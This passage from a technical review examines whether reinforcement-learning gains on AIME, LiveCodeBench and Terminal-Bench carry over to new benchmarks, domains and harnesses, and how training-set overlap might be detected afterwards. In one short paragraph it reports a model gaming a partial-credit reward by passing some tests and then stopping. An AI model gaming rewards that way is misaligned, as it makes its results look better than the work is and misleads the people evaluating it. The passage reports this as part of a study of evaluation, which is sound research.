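Whether an exam was new to a model depends on the dates of the model's training data, which developers often leave out. The ConSPO experiments in the table used DeepScaleR's training set, about 40,000 problems from AIME, AMC (an easier contest that feeds into AIME), Omni-MATH and a collection called Still. Chen, Yang and colleagues combined the DeepScaleR set with NuminaMath, removed problems that shared nine consecutive words with common benchmarks, and kept about 49,000. Both papers used a training set that includes AIME problems to prepare models for AIME, and neither gives a cut-off date for the training problems.

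The DeepScaleR set was already in use by May 2025, and all four starting models in the ConSPO paper date from 2025, so AIME 2026 was very probably absent from every stage of their training. DeepSeek released the R1-Distill models in January 2025, before AIME 2025, so those models had not been trained on that exam at release, but the reinforcement-learning data may include it. Qwen3 came out after AIME 2025, so a large gain by Qwen3-4B on that exam is not clean evidence of transfer. The *Rufus-Air* team screened both its reinforcement-learning tasks and its fine-tuning data against all three exams.

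In the ConSPO paper, GRPO added an average of 9.3 points on AIME 2024, 4.3 on AIME 2025 and 8.6 on AIME 2026. If leaked problems had caused the smaller gain on AIME 2025, the gain on AIME 2026 should have been small too. It seems more likely that AIME 2025 happened to have fewer problems on which this training helps. This pattern also weakens the case for overfitting in the retest of 17 models, which had only the 2024 and 2025 exams, but it hardly explains why LIMR's gain disappeared.

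The ConSPO paper probably overstates its gains somewhat on all three exams because, as described earlier, gains are inflated when a team tests models repeatedly, here every 100 steps, and reports each method's best performance.

### What the gain on a new exam consists of

The limit on answer length complicates these results further. The ConSPO team let the R1-Distill models write about 8,000 tokens per answer, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed about 32,000. The longer limit alone seems to give the starting model as much as GRPO did:

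| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 8,000 tokens | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| After GRPO, 8,000 tokens | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Starting model, 32,000 tokens | 28.7% | 22.3% |

The two teams used different software and settings, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but the 7-billion-parameter model shows a similar pattern. GRPO raised its scores to 50.0% and 35.9% under the short limit, while the untrained version reached 52.3% and 39.0% under the long one. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit, a useful skill that would carry over to every future AIME but is different from solving harder problems.

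The gains in *AceReason-Nemotron* are harder to explain this way, because Chen, Yang and colleagues tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens. But their results don't establish whether the gain was larger on AIME 2024 or AIME 2025. For the 7-billion-parameter starting model, they used DeepSeek's published score of 55.5% on AIME 2024, but ran AIME 2025 themselves and got 39.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured 39.0% on AIME 2025, but only 52.3% on AIME 2024. Using 52.3% as the starting score would raise the AIME 2024 gain from 13.5 points to 16.7, which is more than the 14.6-point gain on AIME 2025.

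Before its reasoning stage, the Amazon model already scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 and 90.0% on AIME 2026, which left only about three problems to gain on each exam. After that stage, its score fell by less than one problem on each exam but rose by 5.3 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The small AIME losses are therefore poor evidence that the training failed.

A model's pass@1 can also rise while the range of problems it can solve narrows. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on mathematics beat its starting model on all three AIME exams when both models had only a few attempts per problem. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2026, the starting model solved 11 problems at least once (36.7%) and the trained model solved 9 (30.0%), a difference small enough that it may be chance. By contrast, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that their trained models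 were still ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 after 64 attempts.

### Programming problems with dates

LiveCodeBench has an advantage over AIME because it adds new problems throughout the year. Its version numbers need some care, since each release extends the same collection, and a score "on version 6" may or may not include older problems. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving dates. Their version 5 covers August 2024 to the start of February 2025, and their version 6 covers the three months after that. They trained first on mathematics and then on 8,520 problems from programming contests, which makes it possible to see what each stage added:

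| Model and training stage | Gain on version 5 | Gain on version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | +6.8 | +3.5 |
| 7B, programming | +7.4 | +6.5 |
| 7B, both stages | +14.2 | +10.0 |
| 14B, mathematics | +5.5 | +3.0 |
| 14B, programming | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| 14B, both stages | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Most of the total gain held on the newer problems. The gain from mathematics training roughly halved in both models, while the gain from programming training held up much better. Mathematics training may help mainly with types of problem that were less common in the newer set. The team found that it helped most on mathematical programming topics, although it also raised scores on the others.

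The 7-billion-parameter model also solved 30 problems in version 5 and 23 in version 6 that its starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. This is stronger evidence of new ability than a rise in pass@1, which could come entirely from greater reliability on problems the starting model sometimes solved.

DeepSeek released the starting models before the version 6 problems appeared, so their training data probably didn't include those problems. The paper on the trained models came out in May 2025, just after the version 6 period ended, so some of the problems could in principle have been in the data used for the later training. The team searched for copies by matching both text and original web addresses, which makes direct reuse unlikely.

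By September 2026, version 6 no longer had this advantage because its problems were well over a year old. The *Rufus-Air* coding stage raised the model's score on version 6 from 68.6% to 75.9%. This shows improvement on LiveCodeBench, but showing transfer to newer problems would require a result on a later set.

### From one domain to another

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether gains reach other kinds of work altogether. They took 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its starting model on 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, such as medical, legal and financial questions. For each domain they calculated

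$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t\,(T_t - S_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of problems in benchmark $t$, $R_t$ the number of runs, and $T_t$ and $S_t$ the scores of the trained and starting models. Larger benchmarks therefore count for more. GSM8K's school-level problems make up almost half of the mathematics average, and AIME 2024 about a sixth.

On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer between mathematics and programming, which need similar step-by-step reasoning, but not to knowledge-intensive questions. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, and lost 0.3 on knowledge-intensive questions.

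Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training domain. The positive average there comes entirely from two Absolute Zero models, which gained 30.1 and 25.0 points. Without them, the average change is −0.2 points. The starting models for these two seem to have scored poorly for reasons other than ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.5% on the short Python exercises of MBPP, while the smaller 3B version scored 67.3%. This looks like the underestimated starting scores that Chandak and colleagues found in other papers.

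The second part of the study is more informative because it holds more conditions constant. The team trained three copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain, after removing overlap with the test sets. These are the changes from the starting model on seven of the benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on knowledge questions |
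|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| GSM8K | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| FinBench (finance) | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

The model trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points across all mathematics benchmarks and lost 1.8 outside them. Much of that loss was in finance, and its scores on the other four knowledge benchmarks changed by less than 3 points. Results can also differ widely within a domain. The model trained on programming gained 14.1 points on one programming benchmark, lost 12.2 on another, and did slightly worse than before on LiveCodeBench.

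The losses outside mathematics also depend on the starting model. When the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and an average of 1.4 points in other domains. Both gains were statistically significant.

### Why another domain is a harder test

AIME 2026 has the same answer format as AIME 2024, whole numbers from 0 to 999, and draws on the same school mathematics, so nearly everything a model can learn from practising for AIME will still help. A new domain changes most of these conditions at once, so it can tell apart some explanations that a new exam cannot:

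| What training taught the model | Gain on next year's exam? | Gain in another domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to old problems | No | No |
| Standard techniques for this contest | Yes | Rarely |
| Finishing within the length limit | Yes | Yes, if answers there are long |
| More careful reasoning in general | Yes | Yes, if the model knows the facts |

A failure in the new domain is harder to interpret, because a model may reason better than before and still get a medical question wrong if it lacks the medical knowledge. Rewarding correct mathematics cannot teach it that knowledge. The losses on MedQA and FinBench are therefore evidence against a general improvement, but not against an improvement in contest mathematics.

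Gains in a new domain also need checking. The model trained on knowledge questions gained 4.4 points on AIME 2024, slightly more than the model trained on mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the skills needed for structured problems. A simpler possibility is that any of this training teaches the model to finish its answers within the token limit, since the team trained with a context of 8,192 tokens and tested with a limit of about 16,000. Testing the starting model with a longer limit would help decide between these explanations.

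Other mathematics contests lie between these extremes. They have different setters and their answers need not be whole numbers, but they require no new subject knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model in *AceReason-Nemotron* gained 14.6 points on AIME 2025, 7.6 on HMMT 2025 and 11.0 on BRUMO 2025, a contest run at Brown University. The model had therefore learned more from its training than the conventions of AIME, although the gains are not directly comparable because the contests differ in difficulty.

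## Do gains on agentic coding tasks hold on later versions?

A new version of an agentic benchmark may change the task length, time limit and surrounding software all at once, whereas a new AIME exam keeps the format of the old one. There are therefore more reasons a training gain might not carry over. The most direct evidence comes from Mehta and colleagues, who trained Kimi K2.7 Code and tested it on three versions of Terminal-Bench and three other benchmarks. Most studies of smaller models found much less transfer.

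### One pass through 1,700 tasks

Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active at a time. Mehta and colleagues trained it without worked examples from a stronger model, so any gains came from reinforcement learning alone.

In 1,000 of the tasks, which use the SWE-bench format, the model receives a real software project and a request for a specific change. Hidden "fail-to-pass" tests check the requested behaviour, which the original code lacks, and "pass-to-pass" tests check that existing features still work. In the other 700, which use the Terminal-Bench format, the model must produce a finished piece of work in a command-line environment, and a hidden program grades it against several criteria.

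The reward for an attempt is

$$R = G \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

where $F_j$ is the result of the $j$th check of the requested behaviour, $N$ is the number of such checks, and $G$ is 1 if every pass-to-pass test succeeds and 0 otherwise. An attempt that meets all 12 requested checks but fails one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns nothing, so the model can't make up for broken features by adding new ones. The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, and there the reward is simply the share of criteria met.

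The team made one pass through the training tasks, in 108 steps, and had decided beforehand to report the final checkpoint. The team reports comparing every training task with all six benchmarks and finding no overlap, but does not describe the comparison, which may have missed reworded tasks. Surge AI collected the tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 came out, which is stronger evidence against overlap with those benchmarks.

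### Six gains and their uncertainty

DeepSWE asks for new features in existing software. SWE-Marathon asks for complete systems, some of which would take an expert hundreds of hours. The table gives the number of tasks solved before and after training:

| Benchmark | Released | Before | After | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | 439 of 731 (60.1%) | 474 of 731 (64.8%) | +4.7 | −0.2 to +9.7 |
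| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 60 of 89 (67.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | +14.6 | +1.8 to +26.8 |
| DeepSWE | May 2026 | 35 of 113 (31.0%) | 49 of 113 (43.4%) | +12.4 | −0.2 to +24.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | June 2026 | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | +20.0 | −3.2 to +42.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | July 2026 | 1 of 74 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | +10.7 | +2.5 to +20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | August 2026 | 0 of 66 (0.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | +7.6 | +0.6 to +16.5 |

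The team reported results for all six benchmarks it tested. Three of the six intervals include zero, and the three that exclude it are for the versions of Terminal-Bench.

To get a firmer answer about new tasks, Mehta and colleagues pooled DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and Terminal-Bench 4, the three independent task sets released after data collection. They left out Terminal-Bench 3 because it shares most of its tasks with version 4. Both models attempted the same number of tasks, so if training made no difference, each should account for about half of the successes on each benchmark. The trained model would then have 42 successes on DeepSWE, 3 on SWE-Marathon and 2.5 on Terminal-Bench 4, for a total of 47.5, but it had 59. The excess of 11.5 is about 2.9 standard deviations ($p = 0.004$).

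DeepSWE contributes 7 of those 11.5 tasks, but the result holds without it. On the other two benchmarks combined, the starting model solved 1 of 86 tasks and the trained model solved 10 ($p \approx 0.008$ on an exact version of the same test).

These probabilities account for chance in the choice of tasks and in single attempts, but not in training, because the team trained only one model. A second training run with the same recipe could turn out quite differently. The team also ran each benchmark only once per model. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of smaller terminal agents, reports that its training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps and that less noise in the computing infrastructure could prevent this.

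The starting model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, which reported an average of 67.4% over three runs. A second tester, Vals AI, measured 67.0%. Surge AI, however, ran the trained model on its own systems, so some of the 14.6-point gain could come from the change of systems. Ivison and colleagues found that faster sandboxes, the isolated computers on which agents work, can raise scores because fewer attempts run out of time. The change could also make the gain look smaller than it is, since on DeepSWE the starting model did worse on Surge AI's systems than on the public leaderboard. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled result for the remaining three independent task sets is weaker but still significant ($p = 0.02$).

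On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's 74 attempts failed because of the harness, and the team did not score them. Counting them as failures lowers the final score from 12.1% to 10.8% and the gain to 9.4 points, which is still significant ($p = 0.016$).

The starting model could also have seen some of the tests. Kimi K2.7 Code is a 2026 model, whereas SWE-Bench Pro dates from 2025, and 61 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 had been public since November 2025. The paper gives neither the model's release date nor the end date of its training data, so dates alone cannot rule out exposure to the mid-2026 benchmarks either. The starting model is unlikely to have known the solutions to Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, since it solved one of 74 tasks in the first and none of 66 in the second. It could still have seen test material that only became useful after reinforcement learning.

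Surge AI sells training tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Choosing the checkpoint in advance and reporting every benchmark tested leaves less room to select flattering results, but a replication by another group would be more convincing than either.

### Why near-misses matter

The starting model nearly passed many of the tasks it failed. In Surge AI's own DeepSWE run, it failed 83 of the 113 tasks, but the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place. It therefore failed 16 of the 137 tests, which meant it failed the task. The trained model passed all 137 tests.

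When one missed requirement fails a task, a small improvement in care can produce a large gain. Suppose a model meets each requirement with a probability of 95% before training and 97% after, independently of the others. Its chance of completing a task is then:

| Requirements in the task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 54% | +18 points |
| 60 | 5% | 16% | +11 points |

The numbers are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, but the pattern resembles the gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3. An improvement can transfer completely and still produce a smaller gain in points on a harder version.

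Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same tasks to find out what had changed. The starting model tended to drop a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break existing features, or check its work against a false assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes. When asked to build a decompressor on a machine with no reference program, it first wrote a compressor so it could produce test data and check that decompression restored the original.

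The pairs described all come from tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model solved, so the comparison was unlikely to make the trained model look worse. On tasks that the starting model solved and the trained model failed, the trained model might show the same good habits, which would mean those habits don't determine success, or it might make new mistakes.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, tested one such habit, checking the work before declaring it finished. This was among the best predictors of success in attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the habit in training made the model check more often but did not improve its scores beyond those from ordinary training. Penalising repetitive loops did help. A habit that accompanies success may therefore contribute little to it, at least in a small model.

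### A similar gain in T1

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, report that reinforcement learning raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by the same 14.6 points, or 13 tasks. The Tencent-led team started from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which scored 43.8%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning on 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks then raised it to 64.0%.

This figure is less reliable than Surge AI's because the team tested a checkpoint on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps and reported the best one. The score reached 56.2% after ten steps, stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from step 20 to step 60, and then rose to 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. All of the early checkpoints show a gain of 6 to 8 points. The rest of the gain comes from the late rise, which may be partly real and partly chance.

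Two other benchmarks provide a check on the chosen model. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 23.6 to 27.9. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a separate set of 100 tasks, it raised the share solved from 28.3% to 38.0%. But Terminal-Bench Hard comes from the same paper as the method that generated T1's training tasks, so it may resemble those tasks more than its name suggests.

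Most of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from medium-difficulty tasks, where the score rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%. A later version made up mainly of hard tasks might therefore show a much smaller gain.

T1 and Kimi K2.7 Code both gained 13 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but T1 took an average of 94 turns per task after reinforcement learning, three times as many as before, while Kimi K2.7 Code came to need fewer steps. On DeepSWE its median attempt took 98 steps after training, compared with 150 before, and on Terminal-Bench 3 it took 78 instead of 102. Apparently T1 learned to persist and Kimi K2.7 Code learned to waste less effort. Gains that depend on persistence are more vulnerable to a tighter time limit.

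### From a study's own tasks to Terminal-Bench

Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a score on held-out tasks from their own training collection, so their results do not show how much of the improvement failed to carry over to the outside benchmarks. Three other projects allow a comparison between held-out tasks and outside benchmarks.

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate 3,255 terminal tasks and trained three small models on them. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained on 8,770 tasks, some of them from *Endless Terminals*. It proposes a new training method, but the table uses its results for ordinary GRPO. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and scheduling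 meetings.

| Study | Starting model | Own held-out tasks | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Endless Terminals* | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| *Endless Terminals* | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| *Endless Terminals* | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |
| *ECHO* | Qwen3-8B | 34.2% → 54.9% | 1.6% → 2.7% |
| *ECHO* | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 38.5% → 63.5% | 5.6% → 7.6% |
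| *ECHO* | Qwen3-14B | 35.3% → 60.3% | 4.3% → 5.2% |
| Office tasks | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10.0% → 27.5% | 44.9% → 47.7% |

In every row, the gain on Terminal-Bench is much smaller than the gain on tasks like those the model was trained on. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 points on those tasks but only 1.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is about one task out of 89.

The largest transfer in the *Endless Terminals* rows, 5.6 points, may come mostly from a low starting score. Gandhi and colleagues report that training raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B from 1.1% to 6.7%. Shrivastava and colleagues, who appear from the descriptions to have started with the same model, report a rise from 5.6% to 7.6%. Gandhi and colleagues used their own minimal harness, while Shrivastava and colleagues used Terminus 2, the harness built for Terminal-Bench. If the fine-tuned model started low because the minimal harness was new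 to it, a good part of the 5.6 points came from learning to use that harness.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested their models on two further sets between these extremes. One is a set of 71 tasks drawn partly from Terminal-Bench 1.0. The other is Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set made for small models. For Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO, the gains fall steadily from set to set, but the picture changes when they are expressed as multiples of the starting score:

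| Test | Gain | Final score as a multiple of starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Own held-out tasks | +20.7 points | 1.6 |
| Tasks partly from Terminal-Bench 1.0 | +9.2 points | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Lite | +4.6 points | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +1.1 points | 1.7 |

For this model, the apparent decay largely reflects the difficulty of the tests. The Qwen3-14B results support that reading less, since the model's multiple falls from 1.7 on its own tasks to 1.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The last step of the series also changes the harness, which mixes the effects of new tasks and new tools.

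Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Gandhi and colleagues examined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that their best model never solved. In 39% of them it got stuck repeating the same commands, and in 26% it ran out of turns. About half failed early with wrong solutions, often in fields such as cryptanalysis or bioinformatics, where the model lacked knowledge that practice with files and logs would not supply.

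In the worst case, a model's score on an outside benchmark falls while it improves on the tasks it trains on. Yao and colleagues saw this in an early experiment that gave partial credit, where the model learned to pass some of the tests and then stop. The decline disappeared when they started from a model with broader fine-tuning. Mehta and colleagues also gave partial credit, but Kimi K2.7 Code did not have this problem, perhaps because it could already complete many of the tasks.

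### From office work to software

The model trained on office tasks also improved on SWE-Bench Pro, from 20.5% to 26.3%, although no training task involved software engineering. This gain cannot be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning, because the model had first imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the same office tasks by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. The published results do not separate the effects of the two stages on this benchmark.

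*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's attempts at all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after training, which is more informative than examples of newly solved tasks. The share of attempts in which the model ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112, and it reread less of what it had already seen.

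The team also closely examined 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that only the trained model had solved. The net gain was about 42 tasks, so if those counts come from the same runs, the trained model failed about 35 tasks that the starting model had solved. McNemar's test on 77 against 35 gives $p \approx 0.0001$, strong evidence that the model improved overall, but the case analysis did not cover the 35 losses. The counts may come partly from other runs, because the paper lists 12 newly solved tasks in the team's own 40-task holdout, where the trained model's score of 27.5% means it solved only 11.

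The same model improved on three outside tests of tool use, by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4. Toolathlon is the least independent of the three because it inspired the training collection, which reuses some of its tools, and its scores influenced the choice of starting model and teacher. That may be why the model gained more on Toolathlon than on the other four outside tests.

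### Does the gain survive a new harness?

A later version of a benchmark may come with a different harness, and developers use many others in practice. Kimi K2.7 Code was trained in a simple command loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent. Mehta and colleagues tested it with two harnesses that were not used in training, Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Code on SWE-Marathon, and it gained more than 14 points on both benchmarks. The improvement therefore does not require the training harness. Whether switching harnesses reduced the gain is unknown, because the team ran each benchmark with only one harness.

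Ivison and colleagues ran the same tasks with several. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in their own harness and tested it on Terminal-Bench Lite:

| Harness | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | +16.2 points |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | +13.7 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | +12.9 points |
| Terminus 2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | +8.2 points |

The model kept between half and five-sixths of its gain in the other harnesses. The team chose the checkpoint by its score on this benchmark, which probably inflates the figure for the training harness a little. Even so, the drop with Terminus 2 suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to the tools it trained with.

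Yang and colleagues trained and tested T1 with Terminus 2 throughout, and they point out that this gave it an advantage over the commercial models in their comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% with Terminus 2, just below T1, but 70.1% with Claude Code.

### Model size, task quality or similar format?

On Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, the effect of training in these studies ranges from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 14.6. Model size alone explains little of this variation. When Ivison and colleagues applied one recipe to four models, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 3.4 points for the model with 2 billion parameters, 9.1 for those with 4 billion and 9 billion, and 0.3 for the one with 27 billion. The largest model belongs to a newer generation and already scored 43.6%, so it may have had little left to learn from the training tasks. T1's starting model scored nearly the same, 43.8%,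 before any extra training. Training on 14,601 Tmax tasks with pass-or-fail rewards raised its score only to 47.2%, while the full T1 recipe raised it to 64.0%. Yang and colleagues caution that the tasks, the reward and the starting point all differed between those two runs.

The starting model matters, though, because it has to succeed often enough to learn. In the original study, training on the tasks from *Endless Terminals* added 1.2 to 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ivison and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen3.5-9B on these tasks and gained 7.9 points on version 2.1. They also used a different algorithm and allowed longer attempts, so the stronger starting model may not explain the whole difference.

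Ivison and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 13 collections of tasks with the same recipe, which makes their study the best available evidence on the choice of tasks. Five of the collections show how little the obvious explanations help. The third column gives the share of tasks that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved, as a measure of how easy they are:

| Training tasks | Number | Solved by Gemini 3 Flash | Gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
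|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | 13,000 | 49% | +9.1 points |
| Endless Terminals | 2,400 | 92% | +7.9 points |
| SWE-Smith | 59,000 | 54% | +6.8 points |
| CLI-Gym | 1,500 | 41% | +4.1 points |
| TerminalTraj | 5,500 | 54% | −4.6 points |

The number of tasks doesn't predict the gain, and neither does their difficulty or similarity in format. SWE-Smith consists of bug fixes, yet it helped far more than TerminalTraj, whose tasks come from the terminal. The scores have standard errors of one to two points, which leaves the order of the top three uncertain but is too small to explain their lead over TerminalTraj.

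There is better evidence that task quality affects the gains. A language model classified 76.4% of the original Tmax tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. Training on the tasks before repair added 10.4 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, and training on the repaired collection added 16.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gains were 6.8 and 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yao and colleagues discarded tasks with poor tests from an earlier release of the collection, keeping fewer than 30%, and report that gains on version 2.1 were on average 30% larger than with the full set. That average covers four models, and the percentage increase can be large even for a small improvement if the original gain was close to zero.

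There is some evidence, though weaker, that training on more environments helps. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, shows scores on SWE-bench Verified rising as the model trained on about 120,000 coding environments. But more environments also meant more training, so the result does not show how much the model would have improved with the same amount of training on fewer environments.

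Two studies of other kinds of agent also suggest that similarity between training and test tasks matters less than one might expect. *CrossEnv* (2026), which combines several tool environments in a single task, found gains even on the outside tasks least similar to its training data, and the gains were not consistently larger on more similar tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in four settings, including online shopping and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and found that more complex training tasks correlated with better performance elsewhere. With only four settings, that correlation could easily have another cause.

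The results from Kimi K2.7 Code are consistent with this. Its smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as most of its training tasks and uses a harness similar to the one used in training. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so faulty tests may have limited that gain.

### Training on one version and testing on the next

None of these studies trains a model on one version of an agentic benchmark and tests it on the next. Mehta and colleagues trained on separate tasks and tested on all three versions of Terminal-Bench. Shrivastava and colleagues come closest to comparing a benchmark with its replacement, but they did not train on either version, and only some of the tasks in their earlier set came from Terminal-Bench 1.0.

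One reason is that Terminal-Bench is small. No numbered release has had more than 89 tasks, while the terminal studies described here trained on hundreds or thousands. Gandhi and colleagues generated their own tasks because they considered existing benchmarks far too small for reinforcement learning. A model trained on 89 tasks would probably memorise parts of them, so its score on the next version would be very informative, while its score on the old one would be nearly useless.

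## Can overlap be detected after reinforcement learning?

Outsiders who doubt a "no overlap" statement often have the trained model but not its training data, so they can't search the data for copies. The prefix test that exposed Qwen's knowledge of MATH-500 checks whether a model was trained on a given text, not whether it practised a task through reinforcement learning. Membership inference is meant to fill this gap by estimating, from a model's behaviour on a single task, whether that task was in the training data.

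Researchers usually judge such a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen seen task higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Why likelihood gives so little away

Most older detectors measure how probable a text is under the model. A text from the training data should be more probable, and so have lower perplexity. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text seen in training contains few very improbable ones.

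Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning leave this kind of trace because they raise the probability of particular texts. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so it does not train the model to reproduce the published solution that a detector would check.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They mixed 64 MATH-500 problems into 640 training problems for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. They then used the probability of the reference solutions to tell the two groups apart:

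| Model | AUC, average loss | AUC, Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| RLVR, 10 steps (matched to one pass) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RLVR, 20 steps (matched to two passes) | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Average loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank texts in the same order. After 20 steps of RLVR, the perplexity of the reference solutions had risen by about 75% for seen and unseen problems alike.

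Exposure did show in the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the seen problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones. The size of the resulting 8.2-point gap is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9), and more of the gap comes from the fall than from the rise. Still, a likelihood detector can find no difference between the two groups even when the model's accuracy on them differs.

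### Asking for a different solution

Tao and colleagues designed a detector, Self-Critique, around what reinforcement learning does change. A model that has repeatedly earned rewards on a task tends to settle on one way of solving it. Self-Critique tests whether the model can leave that path:

1. The model answers the task, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. It receives the task again with its first answer and a request for a different solution.
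3. The detector calculates the entropy at each token of both answers.
4. It scores how similar the two sequences of entropies are. A high score suggests that the task was in the training data.

Entropy measures how undecided the model is at a given point. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

This is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is evenly split between two. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two sequences and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for their lengths, the score is

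$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(n_1,n_2)}{\max(n_1,n_2)}$$

where zeros fill up the shorter sequence before the cosine is calculated.

In an invented example, the first answer has four tokens with entropies (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). If the second answer has (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96, and the score is also 0.96 because the lengths match. If the second answer has five tokens with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the cosine is 0.70, and the length factor of 4/5 reduces the score to 0.56.

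The comparison is fragile because it goes position by position. If the second answer repeated the first with one extra, fully predictable token at the start, every peak would shift by one position and the score in this example would drop from 1 to 0.

The method needs the first answer as a point of reference. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional solution without showing the model a first answer, detection fell to nearly chance level. The method requires token probabilities but not access to the model's internals. Using the three most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as using fifty.

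### The RL-MIA test bed

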